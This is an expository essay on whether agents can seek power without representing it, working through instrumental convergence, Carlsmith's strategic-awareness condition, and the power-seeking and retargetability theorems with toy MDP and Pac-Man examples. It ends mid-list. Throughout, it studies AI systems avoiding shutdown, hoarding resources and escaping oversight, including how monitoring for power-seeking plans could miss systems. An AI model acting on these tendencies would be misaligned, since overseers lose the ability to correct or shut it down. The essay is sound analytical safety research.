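# Can an agent seek power without representing power? What the optimality and retargetability theorems show

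## The claim and the ideas it depends on

In the literature on AI risk, power-seeking is behaviour by which an agent gains or keeps the means of affecting what happens next, such as money, computing resources, freedom from interference, or its own continued operation. Many researchers expect capable AI systems to seek power by default because it helps with nearly any goal. They call this idea instrumental convergence, and much of the worry about humans losing control of advanced AI rests on it.

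In the usual account of power-seeking, an agent works out that having more money or staying switched on would help it achieve its goal, and plans accordingly. Two sets of theorems, from 2021 and 2022, seem to make this understanding unnecessary. They show that in certain environments most goals lead an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown, and the proofs don't assume that the agent has a concept of power. Some readers have concluded that an agent can seek power without having such a concept. Whether they are right affects which AI systems are cause for concern.

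### From useful to pursued

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Final goals are things an agent values for their own sake, and instrumental values are things worth having as means. Bostrom argues that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

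Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. An agent whose goal extends into the future can often make success more likely if it still exists later, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, had made a similar argument in 2008 about what he called "basic AI drives".

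In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) splits the thesis into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The second does not follow from the first. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but that does not mean Thorstad would rob a bank tomorrow given the chance to get away with it, since other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Similarly, an agent with several goals can find power useful and still not pursue it. Thorstad's main target is the stronger claim that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, but this objection applies earlier, at the step from usefulness to pursuit.

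Bostrom's argument relies on the agent's understanding to get from "this would help" to "I will do this". The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise its instrumental reasons, so Bostrom concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence, which would miss very few of them. Later writers often pass over this step quickly. In a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024, *Artificial Intelligence*) define instrumental convergence purely as a claim about which subgoals are useful, then remark that we might expect sufficiently advanced goal-directed systems to pursue them.

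One can also close the gap by assumption. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning that it always takes the option with the highest average value by the standard of its own goals. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will seek power, because an option can increase its power and still not be its best option, once one counts what the agent gives up to get that power. Tarsney still finds some truth in the convergence claim, but doubts how much it predicts, since without information about an agent's goals there is often no fact about which of its options offers more power. The theorem papers begin from a similar assumption.

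### Strategic awareness

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made understanding an explicit condition in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The report examines a six-premise argument that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The argument covers only systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Systems have advanced capabilities if they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They engage in agentic planning if they pursue objectives by making plans from a model of the world and carrying them out.

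By Carlsmith's definition, a planning system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are broad, informed and sophisticated enough to represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and maintaining different forms of power over humans and the real-world environment. Carlsmith's loose test is that the system should be roughly as good as a person at predicting, for instance, what would happen if it tried to prevent its own shutdown, and should use the same models to generate plans. The Go program AlphaGo plans ahead but fails the test because it models only the game. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail it too. A language model might have all the relevant information and still fail if it didn't use that information to produce its plans.

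Carlsmith's definition lets the representation take any form. It also covers a system that does something close enough to planning with such a model that the difference would not affect predictions of its behaviour. So the condition does not require an inner symbol that stands for power.

In Carlsmith's argument, an incentive to seek power is the fact that power would serve a given objective in a given environment. Something has to connect that fact to the system's behaviour, so the argument also requires planning with strategic awareness, which puts a system in a position to recognise the incentive and respond to it. AlphaGo would presumably have played better Go with more computers, but nothing in its model of the board could lead it to acquire them.

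Some of the material in the report supports the opposite view. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek, rewarding the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to lock movable blocks in place as barricades. When the seekers used ramps to climb over, the hiders learned to take the ramps first. Carlsmith presents this as a rudimentary case of a system discovering that resources are useful, though he grants that it is unclear how much planning to ascribe to these agents. They certainly did not represent the effects of holding power over humans.

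In a footnote, Carlsmith sketches a version of instrumental convergence that doesn't require agency. Suppose that a system reliably brings about outcomes of some type in many complex circumstances, that we should expect this behaviour to extend to a new circumstance, and that seeking power there would promote outcomes of that type. Then we should expect the system to seek power there. This argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that the behaviour will extend to the new circumstance. Carlsmith thinks the argument is weaker for a system whose training also selected against visible power-seeking, and strongest when it relies on an expectation that something like agentic planning will develop.

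Carlsmith has kept this condition in later work. In the post *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith counts a system as trying to take over the world only if it actively chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead towards takeover. A later essay by Carlsmith lists this kind of awareness among the prerequisites for the standard loss-of-control scenario. Each prerequisite is also a place to intervene. Carlsmith thinks that systems lacking any one of strategic awareness, coherent planning or long time horizons could do a great deal of useful work without being dangerous in this way.

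If agents could seek power without strategic awareness, withholding that awareness would be a much weaker safeguard. A system that developers kept ignorant of its own situation, or confined to a narrow specialism, could still resist shutdown or hoard resources. The concern would apply to simpler systems and arise earlier. Inspectors who searched networks for plans about power would miss some of the systems that sought it.

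Such systems would not necessarily be as dangerous as the ones Carlsmith describes. Carlsmith fears an adversary that works out how people will try to stop it and prepares for that. A system with a blind tendency to stay switched on would be closer to a pathogen or a computer virus, which Carlsmith mentions as structures optimised to spread that lack the relevant agency. Those do plenty of harm, but they don't plan for people's attempts to contain them.

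### A robot with two choices

Both theorem papers build on a simple kind of model called a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. A reward function defines what counts as doing well by assigning a number to each state.

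Because an agent moves through many states, one needs a way to add the rewards up. The usual method is discounting. Pick a discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, and multiply the reward received t steps from now by γ to the power t. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on then collects

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

When γ is near 0, only the next moments count, and when it is near 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. In the limit as γ approaches 1, only the average reward per step over the long run matters. A reward of r on every step, forever, adds up to a discounted total of r/(1 − γ). An optimal policy has the highest possible discounted total from every starting state.

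Suppose a robot's world has four states: hall, workshop, garden and off. In the hall, the robot can press its own off switch, which turns it off permanently, or enter the workshop. In the workshop, it can stay or go on to the garden, where it then remains. Every action always succeeds. The rewards are 0 for the hall, 1 for the workshop, 3 for the garden and 2 for off. From the hall, the three courses to compare are switching off, staying in the workshop and going on to the garden.

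| Course taken from the hall | Rewards, step by step | Total at γ = 0.9 | Total at γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the off switch | 0, 2, 2, 2, … | 18 | 0.5 |
| Enter the workshop and stay | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 9 | 0.25 |
| Enter the workshop, go on to the garden | 0, 1, 3, 3, … | 25.2 | 0.35 |

At γ = 0.9 the optimal policy is to enter the workshop and then go on to the garden. At γ = 0.2 the robot does better to switch itself off at once, because the garden's higher reward comes a step later and is discounted too heavily. Switching off yields 2γ/(1 − γ), and going to the garden yields γ + 3γ²/(1 − γ). Dividing both by γ and multiplying by 1 − γ gives 2 and 1 + 2γ, so the garden is better exactly when γ is above one half.

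For a far-sighted robot, then, this reward function makes it optimal to avoid shutdown. The optimal policy has only two instructions, to enter when in the hall and to go on when in the workshop, and neither mentions power, options or switches. But this is only one reward function. If the rewards of the garden and the off state were swapped, so that off was worth 3 and the garden 2, pressing the switch would be optimal at every discount rate. A general claim about power-seeking therefore has to include how often each kind of case occurs.

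### What the two papers claim

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in MDPs with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. For an agent that maximises average reward, most also make it optimal to head for larger sets of possible end states, which generally means avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that similar tendencies arise in any retargetable decision procedure, even one that isn't optimal. A procedure is retargetable, roughly, if reshuffling its goal can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Both papers define "most" by taking a goal, reshuffling which outcomes get which values in every possible way, and counting the versions that favour each choice.

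In 2019, critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that fear of power-hungry AI projects human instincts onto machines. Turner and colleagues answer that the tendencies they prove come from symmetries in the layout of the environment and do not depend on anthropomorphism. If the layout alone produces these tendencies, the agent's concepts would seem to be irrelevant, which is why people take the results to bear on whether an agent must understand power to seek it. How much of that inference holds depends on the answers to three questions.

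Whether the robot's two-line rule can seek power depends on the definition of "seek". Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more power than another when it leads, on average, to states with more POWER, which measures how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over many reward functions. If the average over reward functions treats all states alike, entering the workshop qualifies, since the workshop leaves the robot two possible futures and the off state leaves it one, so the rule can seek power in this sense. It cannot by the standard in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, because it contains no plan and makes no prediction.

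The robot's rule contains no knowledge of the world, but the calculation that produced it used the whole map, including what the off switch does and that its effect is permanent. If optimal behaviour requires an accurate model of the environment, either in the agent or in whatever process built it, then the theorems may still depend on that understanding without making it explicit. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has raised an objection of this kind.

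Trained policies may not resemble the agents in the proofs. Nobody computes an optimal policy for a system that acts in the real world. Learning algorithms produce policies from limited experience, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe the full state. They expect their main conclusions to carry over, but they do not prove it. Turner and Tadepalli try to address this gap, and they add that the reward function used in training need not describe the trained agent's goals. Reward changes a network while it learns, and the trained network may do something other than maximise reward.

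## What the 2021 theorems prove about optimal policies

Whether the robot in the hall should press its off switch depends on its rewards. Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed, vary the rewards, and count the reward functions for which each action is optimal. Their theorems cover MDPs with finitely many states, where the agent can see the full state and acts optimally for its reward function.

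Because there are infinitely many reward functions, the proofs compare what an agent could do after each action instead of working out the best policy for each function. Roughly, if everything the agent could do after action A has a counterpart among the things it could do after action B, then at least as many versions of any goal favour B as favour A. Most of the paper's definitions are there to define "counterpart" exactly.

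### Options as visit counts

An option here is a whole course of behaviour: start in some state and follow one policy for ever. Turner and colleagues describe it by how much time the agent spends in each state, discounting later visits just as one discounts later rewards. They call the resulting list a visit distribution. If a policy passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its visit distribution is

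f(γ) = e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …

where e(s) is a list with a 1 in the place for state s and 0 everywhere else. If chance affects where actions lead, f averages over the possible paths. At γ = 0.9, the robot's three courses from the hall look like this:

| Course taken from the hall | Hall | Workshop | Garden | Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the off switch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Enter the workshop and stay | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
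| Enter the workshop, go on to the garden | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 10, or 1/(1 − γ), because the total discounted time is the same whatever the robot does. The total reward is the sum of each entry times that state's reward. With rewards of 1 for the workshop and 3 for the garden, the last row gives 0.9 + 24.3 = 25.2, the same as before.

F(s), the set of all visit distributions available from a state s, is the paper's formal version of the agent's options. It depends only on the environment's layout, not on any reward. In the off state, the agent's only option is to stay off.

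The theorems can ignore options that are never strictly best. Suppose the robot could also walk back and forth between the workshop and the garden. It would earn a weighted average of the two rewards, which can't beat staying wherever the reward is higher. An option is called non-dominated if some reward function, at some discount rate, makes it strictly better than every alternative.

### POWER

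Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, a view well established in philosophy. To measure how much power a state s gives an agent, they take a probability distribution D over reward functions, find the highest total discounted reward the agent can achieve from s under each one, V*(s, γ), and average the results.

This average needs two corrections. The agent collects the reward for its present state whatever it does next, so they subtract it. Totals also tend to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so they rescale to get something like a reward per step:

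POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over D of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The paper's running example has eight states, which one can picture as rooms. From a start room, the agent can switch itself off for good, go left or go right. Each side has an entrance that leads to a lower and an upper room, and the agent can move between those two rooms. On the left, it can stay in the lower room indefinitely but must leave the upper room after one step. On the right, it can stay in either. The two sides are otherwise identical.

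Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent that is off has one possible future, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. In the right lower room the agent can stay, or move up and stay there, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. The left lower room is in between. On the first step the agent can choose the larger of the two rewards, but on the second it gets the lower room's reward whether it stayed put or went up and came back. This pattern repeats, so the POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

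| State | What the agent can do from there | POWER at γ = 0.5 | POWER as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Stay off | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left lower room | Stay, or alternate between rooms | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Right lower room | Stay, alternate, or move up and stay | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When γ is near 0, the left and right rooms are almost equal, because only the next step counts and each room offers two choices for that step.

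These figures depend on D. If D contains only the reward function that rewards being off, then the off state has the highest POWER possible. Anyone who claims that shutdown gives up power therefore needs to specify the distributions for which this is true.

POWER also has no role in how the agent chooses. An optimal agent maximises its own reward function, while POWER averages over many reward functions, most of which the agent doesn't have. An agent could compare the POWER of the states its actions lead to, but the definition of a POWER-seeking action doesn't require it to.

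### Reshuffling a goal

A reward function and all its reshuffled versions make up its orbit. If eight states all have different rewards, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members. A statement such as "right is better than left" holds for most goals if, in every orbit, at least as many members make it true as make the opposite true. Members that make left and right equally good don't count for either side.

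The same reshuffling works for a distribution over reward functions, and a single known reward function is a special case. The results therefore don't rely on anyone being unsure what the agent wants. They count every member of an orbit equally, but they don't show whether such a count predicts the behaviour of any actual agent.

The last definition makes "counterpart" exact. A set of options B contains a copy of a set A if swapping some pairs of states, and leaving the others fixed, turns every option in A into an option in B. In the eight-room example, swapping each left-hand room with the matching room on the right turns staying in the left lower room into staying in the right lower room, and alternating on the left into alternating on the right. The right side therefore contains a copy of the left, plus the option to settle in the upper room. The left side does not contain a copy of the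 right, because it has no option that corresponds to settling in the upper room.

The main argument takes only a few lines. Write A(R) for the best total the agent can get from the options in A under reward function R, and B(R) likewise for B. Let R′ be R with the rewards swapped by the same pairs of states. Whatever the agent can collect from an option in A under R, it can collect from that option's copy in B under R′. So

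A(R) ≤ B(R′).

Swapping twice restores the original rewards, so the same reasoning starting from R′ gives

A(R′) ≤ B(R).

Now suppose that R favours the smaller set, meaning that B(R) < A(R). Put the three inequalities together:

A(R′) ≤ B(R) < A(R) ≤ B(R′).

So R′ favours the larger set, B. Every member of the orbit that favours A therefore has a partner that favours B. No two members share a partner, because swapping back recovers the original, so members that favour A can't outnumber those that favour B.

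For example, suppose a goal gives 1 to the two left-hand rooms and 0 to everything else. The agent collects 1/(1 − γ) from the left lower room and nothing from the right lower room. Swapping the rewards reverses the result.

### More options at every discount rate

Two of the paper's results use this argument directly. Proposition 6.6 concerns states. If F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated options at s′, then for every discount rate from 0 to 1

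POWER(s, γ) ≥ POWER(s′, γ) for most D.

So most versions of any distribution give the right lower room at least as much POWER as the left one, and most give the left one at least as much as the off state. Turner and colleagues point out that these two majorities may not contain the same versions, so it doesn't follow that most versions rank all three states in that order.

Proposition 6.9 concerns actions. Suppose that the options open to an agent that takes action a in state s contain a copy of the options open to it if it takes action a′. Two further conclusions follow, each with its own condition:

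- If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most D.
- If the agent can reach the states that follow a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions (or an action with identical effects) at s, then at every discount rate a is optimal for at least as many versions of any goal as a′ is.

The condition on optimality ensures that swapping rewards doesn't change the value of any action other than a and a′, which the proof requires. If a third action led into some of the same rooms, the swap could improve that action too, and it might become better than both a and a′.

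The robot's hall meets these conditions. Swapping the workshop with the off state turns "press the switch and stay off" into "enter the workshop and stay". So entering the workshop gives the robot a copy of everything it could do by switching off, and the garden as well.

One can check this by assigning the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four states by hand in all 24 ways. At γ = 0.9, entering the workshop is optimal for 16 of these assignments and pressing the switch for 8. At γ = 0.2 the split is 12 to 12, because the garden is a step further away and its reward counts for much less. The guarantee is only that switching off is never optimal for more of the assignments than entering the workshop, so it allows a tie.

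### Where an agent ends up in the long run

Proposition 6.9 holds at every discount rate, but it requires the options to match step by step, a kind of symmetry that Turner and colleagues describe as hard to satisfy. They get broader results by considering an agent that cares only about its average reward over the long run. What happens before this agent settles into its final pattern doesn't affect that average.

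A recurrent state distribution (RSD) describes that pattern by the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. An agent that settles in the right upper room spends all its time there. One that alternates between two rooms on the left spends half its time in each. RSD(s) is the set of all the distributions that an agent can reach from state s.

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these patterns, D₁ and D₂. Suppose D₁ contains a copy of D₂, and no other non-dominated pattern involves any of the same states. Then

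P(D₁, average) ≥ P(D₂, average) for most goals,

where P(D₁, average) is the probability that some pattern in D₁ gives the highest average reward. For a single known reward function this is just 1 or 0, so the theorem again counts the versions of a goal on each side.

Suppose a robot must choose between two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a single room. The other leads to two rooms, each with the same layout as the single room, and the robot can move between them. Most goals make the second door optimal, and Proposition 6.12 shows that it also offers more POWER for most distributions. Turner and colleagues expect such choices to be fairly common wherever actions are irreversible, since many environments contain repeated parts such as similar rooms.

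In the eight-room example, if rewards are uniform random numbers and the agent maximises its average reward, going right is optimal about 47% of the time, going left 29%, and switching off 24%. Going right is exactly twice as likely to be optimal as switching off, because it gives the agent two places to settle and switching off gives it only one.

The result about shutdown, Corollary 6.14, is a special case of the theorem. Suppose that from s the agent can reach, with certainty, at least two states in which it could stay for ever, and let x be one of them. Then

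P(everything in RSD(s) except x, average) ≥ P(x, average) for most goals.

The proof swaps the rewards of x and one other such state. If there is a third, the inequality no longer holds in reverse. In general, this shows only that agents tend not to settle in any one place. A robot might well pass through the centre of a room, but it is unlikely to stay there permanently. Shutdown is different because an agent can't leave the off state, so a policy that doesn't end there must never enter it.

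Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but dropping the usual score. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a game-over state that shows the final position and never changes. If a ghost is immediately to the left, moving left leads to one game-over state, while other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Moving left can be strictly best only if that one state has a higher reward than anywhere else the player could settle. If its reward were swapped with that of one of those other places, moving left would no longer be best.

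The alternatives to immediate death include later game-over states, since each game-over state shows a different final position. The corollary therefore shows that most goals favour not dying now, but not that most favour staying alive indefinitely. The same limit applies to shutdown in general. If a model has a separate off state for each place where a robot might switch off, the corollary covers each off state individually but not all of them as a group.

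### Short horizons and detours

The corollary holds only for average reward. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate γ, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER for a reward-averaging agent also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave to future work whether the result about optimal actions also extends to such γ.

At lower discount rates the conclusion can fail. Suppose the robot's door leads to a corridor, then a stairwell, and only then to a garden and a roof, and that the robot can stay only in the last two. Counting the hall and the off state, there are six states. Give five of them a reward of 1 and the sixth a reward of 0, and go through the six possible positions of the 0:

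- If off has the 0, entering is better.
- If the corridor or the stairwell has it, switching off is better at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, because the robot loses a step of reward on the way.
- If the hall, the garden or the roof has it, the two choices are equally good.

Switching off wins two to one, even though it leaves the robot with one future and entering leaves it with two. If only the long-run average matters, the lost step no longer counts, and entering wins one to zero. The original hall avoided this problem because the robot could stay in the workshop as soon as it arrived, just as it could stay off.

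Even for far-sighted agents, the optimal action doesn't always seek more POWER. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* gives an example in which the agent can reach three long-run outcomes from a state to the north, but only two of those three from a state to the north-east. With uniformly distributed rewards, POWER at γ = 1 is 3/4 to the north and 2/3 to the north-east. But for two thirds of reward functions, going north-east is optimal because it leads to the best outcome without a detour.

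*Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post that followed an early version of the theorems, gives a variant of this example suggested by Rohin Shah, one of the paper's co-authors. College leads to a choice of two careers. Trade school leads to a third, and its graduates can still go to college afterwards. Going to trade school first keeps all three careers open, but most people should go straight to college. Because of this example, the post withdraws an earlier reading of the theorems and concedes that no theorem could show that agents always head for the states with the most power.

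POWER is an average, across goals, of how well the agent could do from a state, so a few goals on which it could do very well can raise the average. The number of goals for which an action is optimal does not depend on the size of the gain. The two measures can therefore disagree, as a mean and a median can. The theorems identify environments in which they agree.

### Reversible actions, cycles and chance

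There was a long online dispute over how many real environments meet the conditions. The conditions are much narrower than one action leaving more options open than another, though one critic argued that readers would take the paper to cover every such situation.

In one of the critic's examples, five states stand in a row, and the last represents shutdown. At each state the agent can stay or move on, but it can never go back. Staying at the first state keeps all five outcomes open and so has the most POWER. But an agent that maximises average reward should stay there only if the first state has the highest reward of the five. With random rewards, it should move on from the first state four times out of five, from the second three times out of four, and from the third two times out of three. So most goals favour each of these steps towards shutdown, even though only one in five makes it best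 to go all the way.

This shows that "most agents avoid shutdown" and "most agents keep as many options open as they can at each step" are separate claims, but it doesn't contradict Corollary 6.14, which concerns where agents end up. Theorem 6.13 implies that most goals favour moving on from the first state, since the agent could settle in any of four states further along. Proposition 6.12 implies that the first state nevertheless has more POWER than the second for most distributions. The two results are sure to favour the same action only when the actions lead to separate sets of outcomes. Here they don't, because an agent that stays for now can still reach everything it could reach by moving on.

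Reversible actions raise a similar difficulty. If a robot can step through a door and come straight back, the same long-run outcomes are available whether it steps through or stays put, so average reward doesn't favor either choice. The paper's Proposition 5.5 implies that the two states also have similar POWER. When two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards, which is 0.01 if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99.

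The published text stays within this limit when it describes forks between irreversible actions. But the limit makes the results fit shutdown better than the other behaviour on Bostrom's list, because an agent that passes up money can often earn some later, while one that switches itself off can't act again. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say they don't yet understand formally when POWER-seeking policies disempower others.

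Their vase example depends on timing in the same way. They suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, since doing so removes options, but it could still break the vase later. If every final state with the vase intact has a counterpart with the vase broken, then each goal whose best outcome preserves the vase has a counterpart whose best outcome destroys it, so equal numbers of goals favor each outcome.

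Cycles of different lengths can also put an environment outside the theorems. A copy has to match exactly the proportions of time the agent spends in each room, so a pattern that splits its time between two rooms can't be a copy of one that keeps it in a single room. Suppose one door leads to a two-room loop that the agent must go round forever, and the other leads to a thousand rooms, in any one of which it can settle. Theorem 6.13 doesn't apply, yet the second door is better for almost every goal, since the average of two rewards can't exceed the larger of them. The paper's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an environment that fails them may still show the tendency. An environment with cycles can also meet the conditions, as the eight-room example does.

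Chance is the most serious obstacle to applying the theorems. The paper states that they apply to stochastic environments, where an action can have several possible results. This is mathematically true, but stochastic environments that meet the theorems' conditions are hard to find. Suppose one action leads to shutdown with probability 0.37 and otherwise to some other outcome. Any copy of that option must contain the same probabilities, so if 0.37 occurs nowhere else in the environment, the option has no copy, however many other options the agent has.

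The critic applied this to Pac-Man. If the game includes a ghost that always moves at random, no policy can be sure of reaching a particular final position, because that position includes the ghost's location. The corollary then doesn't apply, because it requires another state that the agent can be certain of ending up in. Turner and colleagues' claim about Pac-Man therefore depends on the ghosts being predictable at the moment of danger.

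The same problem affects the case that most worries people, in which humans try to turn an agent off. An MDP has only one decision-maker, so the humans must be part of the environment. If at every step there is some minimum chance that they press the switch, and the agent can do nothing about it, then every policy eventually ends in the off state. All policies then earn the same long-run average reward, so there is no tendency to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues remark that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, but only if this is physically possible.

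In practice, slight randomness probably matters less than this suggests. Small changes in the transition probabilities cause only small changes in each option's value at a fixed discount rate below 1, so a clear preference for one action over another should usually remain. This is a reason to expect the tendency in environments that almost have the right symmetries, but not a proof. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the conditions hard to satisfy, and they leave both nearly similar options and suboptimal policies to future work. Turner and Tadepalli took up suboptimal policies the following year.

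## What the 2022 theorems add by dropping optimality

The swapping argument behind the 2021 theorems barely depends on the agent being good at getting what it wants. It requires the agent's choice to change when the rewards of two outcomes are swapped. An agent that always took the worst available option would meet this requirement as easily as one that took the best, because swapping the rewards also changes which option is worst.

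Turner and Tadepalli build their paper on this observation. They replace the optimal policy with any decision rule that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and gives the probability of each outcome. They then compare the rule's choices across all reshuffled versions of that setting. This lets them cover agents that choose badly or partly at random and, in principle, the learning algorithms that produce agents.

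### A ghost, a cherry and an apple

Their main example is again Pac-Man with a ghost to the left, simplified to three possible endings: immediate death, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, and together they make up one orbit.

Consider four ways of choosing an ending:

- A maximiser picks the ending with the highest value.
- A minimiser picks the ending with the lowest value.
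- A noisy chooser, known as a Boltzmann-rational agent, picks each ending with a probability proportional to e^(value/T). The temperature T sets the amount of noise, and here it is 1.
- A satisficer picks at random among all the endings whose value reaches some threshold, here 3.

| Values of death, cherry, apple | Maximiser picks | Minimiser picks | Noisy chooser's chance of surviving | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
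|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Death | Apple | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | Death | Cherry | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | Cherry | Apple | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | Apple | Cherry | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | Cherry | Death | Over 0.999 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | Apple | Death | Over 0.999 | 1 |
| **Orders that favour survival** | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6, with 4 ties |

The maximiser, the minimiser and the noisy chooser each favour survival in four of the six orders. They disagree about which four.

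The satisficer is different because its threshold of 3 excludes only the ending worth 0. If that ending is death, both fruits qualify and Pac-Man is sure to survive. If it is a fruit, death and the other fruit qualify, each with probability one half. So two orders favour survival, four are ties, and none favours death. The paper's caption to this comparison gives the share of orders that strictly favour survival as two thirds under all four rules, but it is one third for the satisficer. The theorem still holds, because it compares the orders that favour survival with those that favour death and leaves out ties.

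The satisficer's result depends on its threshold. At 7 it makes the same choices as the maximiser, favouring survival in four of the six orders and death in the other two. At 0 every ending qualifies, so it picks at random from the three. Two of them are fruits, so it survives with probability 2/3 in every order. Noise also pushes the choice towards a random pick. Above a temperature of about 10.4, the noisy chooser favours survival in every order, even when death has the highest value.

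This applies only to choosing randomly among endings, not to acting at random. A Pac-Man that pressed buttons at random would probably run into the ghost. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two to driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. Their rules assume that the agent can bring about whichever ending it picks.

### What "retargetable" means

The notation p(A | θ) means the probability that a rule picks something from the set A when its setting is θ. In the example, A contains only death, B contains the two fruits, and θ is the list of three values.

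A rule is simply retargetable from A to B if a single reshuffle turns every setting θ with p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) into a setting θ′ with p(A | θ′) < p(B | θ′). Pairing each such θ with its θ′, as in the 2021 proof, then shows that at least as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A.

The stronger version uses several reshuffles. A rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, one can find n reshuffles that meet three conditions:

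1. Each of them turns every setting that favours A into a setting that favours B.
2. The new settings are ones the rule allows.
3. Two different reshuffles never produce the same setting, even when they start from different ones.

Theorem 3.6 states that for such a rule, every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. To prove this, suppose k settings in the orbit favour A. Each of the n reshuffles turns them into k distinct settings that favour B, and by the third condition these n groups don't overlap. So at least n × k settings in the orbit favour B.

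It follows that at most 1/(n + 1) of the settings in each orbit favour A, and the rest favour B or are ties. For the maximiser in Pac-Man, n is 2. Two orders favour death, and swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's in each of them gives the four orders that favour survival. The satisficer meets the same bound mostly through ties.

Turner and Tadepalli show why the third condition is needed with a rule that picks death in three of the six orders and fruit in the other three. Trading any two values reverses the rule's choice, so trading death's value with either the cherry's or the apple's always turns a choice of death into a choice of fruit. But both trades lead to the same three orders, so the split is three to three instead of the four to two that two separate groups of orders would give.

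The setting can be something other than a goal, such as a number from 1 to 6. One rule in the 2022 paper picks death only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers makes the rule pick fruit, so five of the six settings lead to survival.

The paper's example of a rule that is not retargetable is a "stubborn" one that picks death whatever its setting. Reshuffling the setting never changes its choice, so the theorem does not apply to it.

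The definition places a condition only on the settings under which a rule favours A. A rule that picks an ending uniformly at random never favours death, so it counts as retargetable from death to fruit even though its setting has no effect on it. So does a rule that always takes the cherry. The formal term is therefore broader than the ordinary word. It excludes rules that favour A under every setting, but it includes some that no one can steer.

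Nor can one link several of these majorities into a ranking. Suppose a rule chooses among three options with these probabilities:

| Setting | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Two settings out of three favour option 1 over option 2, two favour option 2 over option 3, and two favour option 3 over option 1.

### Why so many rules qualify

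Turner and Tadepalli's Theorem A.13 applies to any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. An option here is a lottery, meaning a list of the probabilities of each outcome. Suppose that B contains n copies of A, meaning that there are n sets of swaps, each of which turns A into a part of B and leaves the other copies alone. Suppose also that these swaps rearrange the available options without introducing new ones. Then at least n times as many versions of any goal favour B as favour A.

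The proof needs two facts. If one reshuffles the goal and the options in the same way, each option keeps its expected utility, so the rule's probabilities stay the same. And a rule is at least as likely to pick something from a set as to pick something from a part of that set. Let θ′ be the goal θ after one of the swaps. Since B contains the copy of A,

p(A | θ) ≤ p(B | θ′).

From here the 2021 proof carries over, with the probability of choosing an option replacing the highest total reward the agent could collect, so the proof no longer needs to assume optimality.

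Besides the four rules in the table, the paper lists two others:

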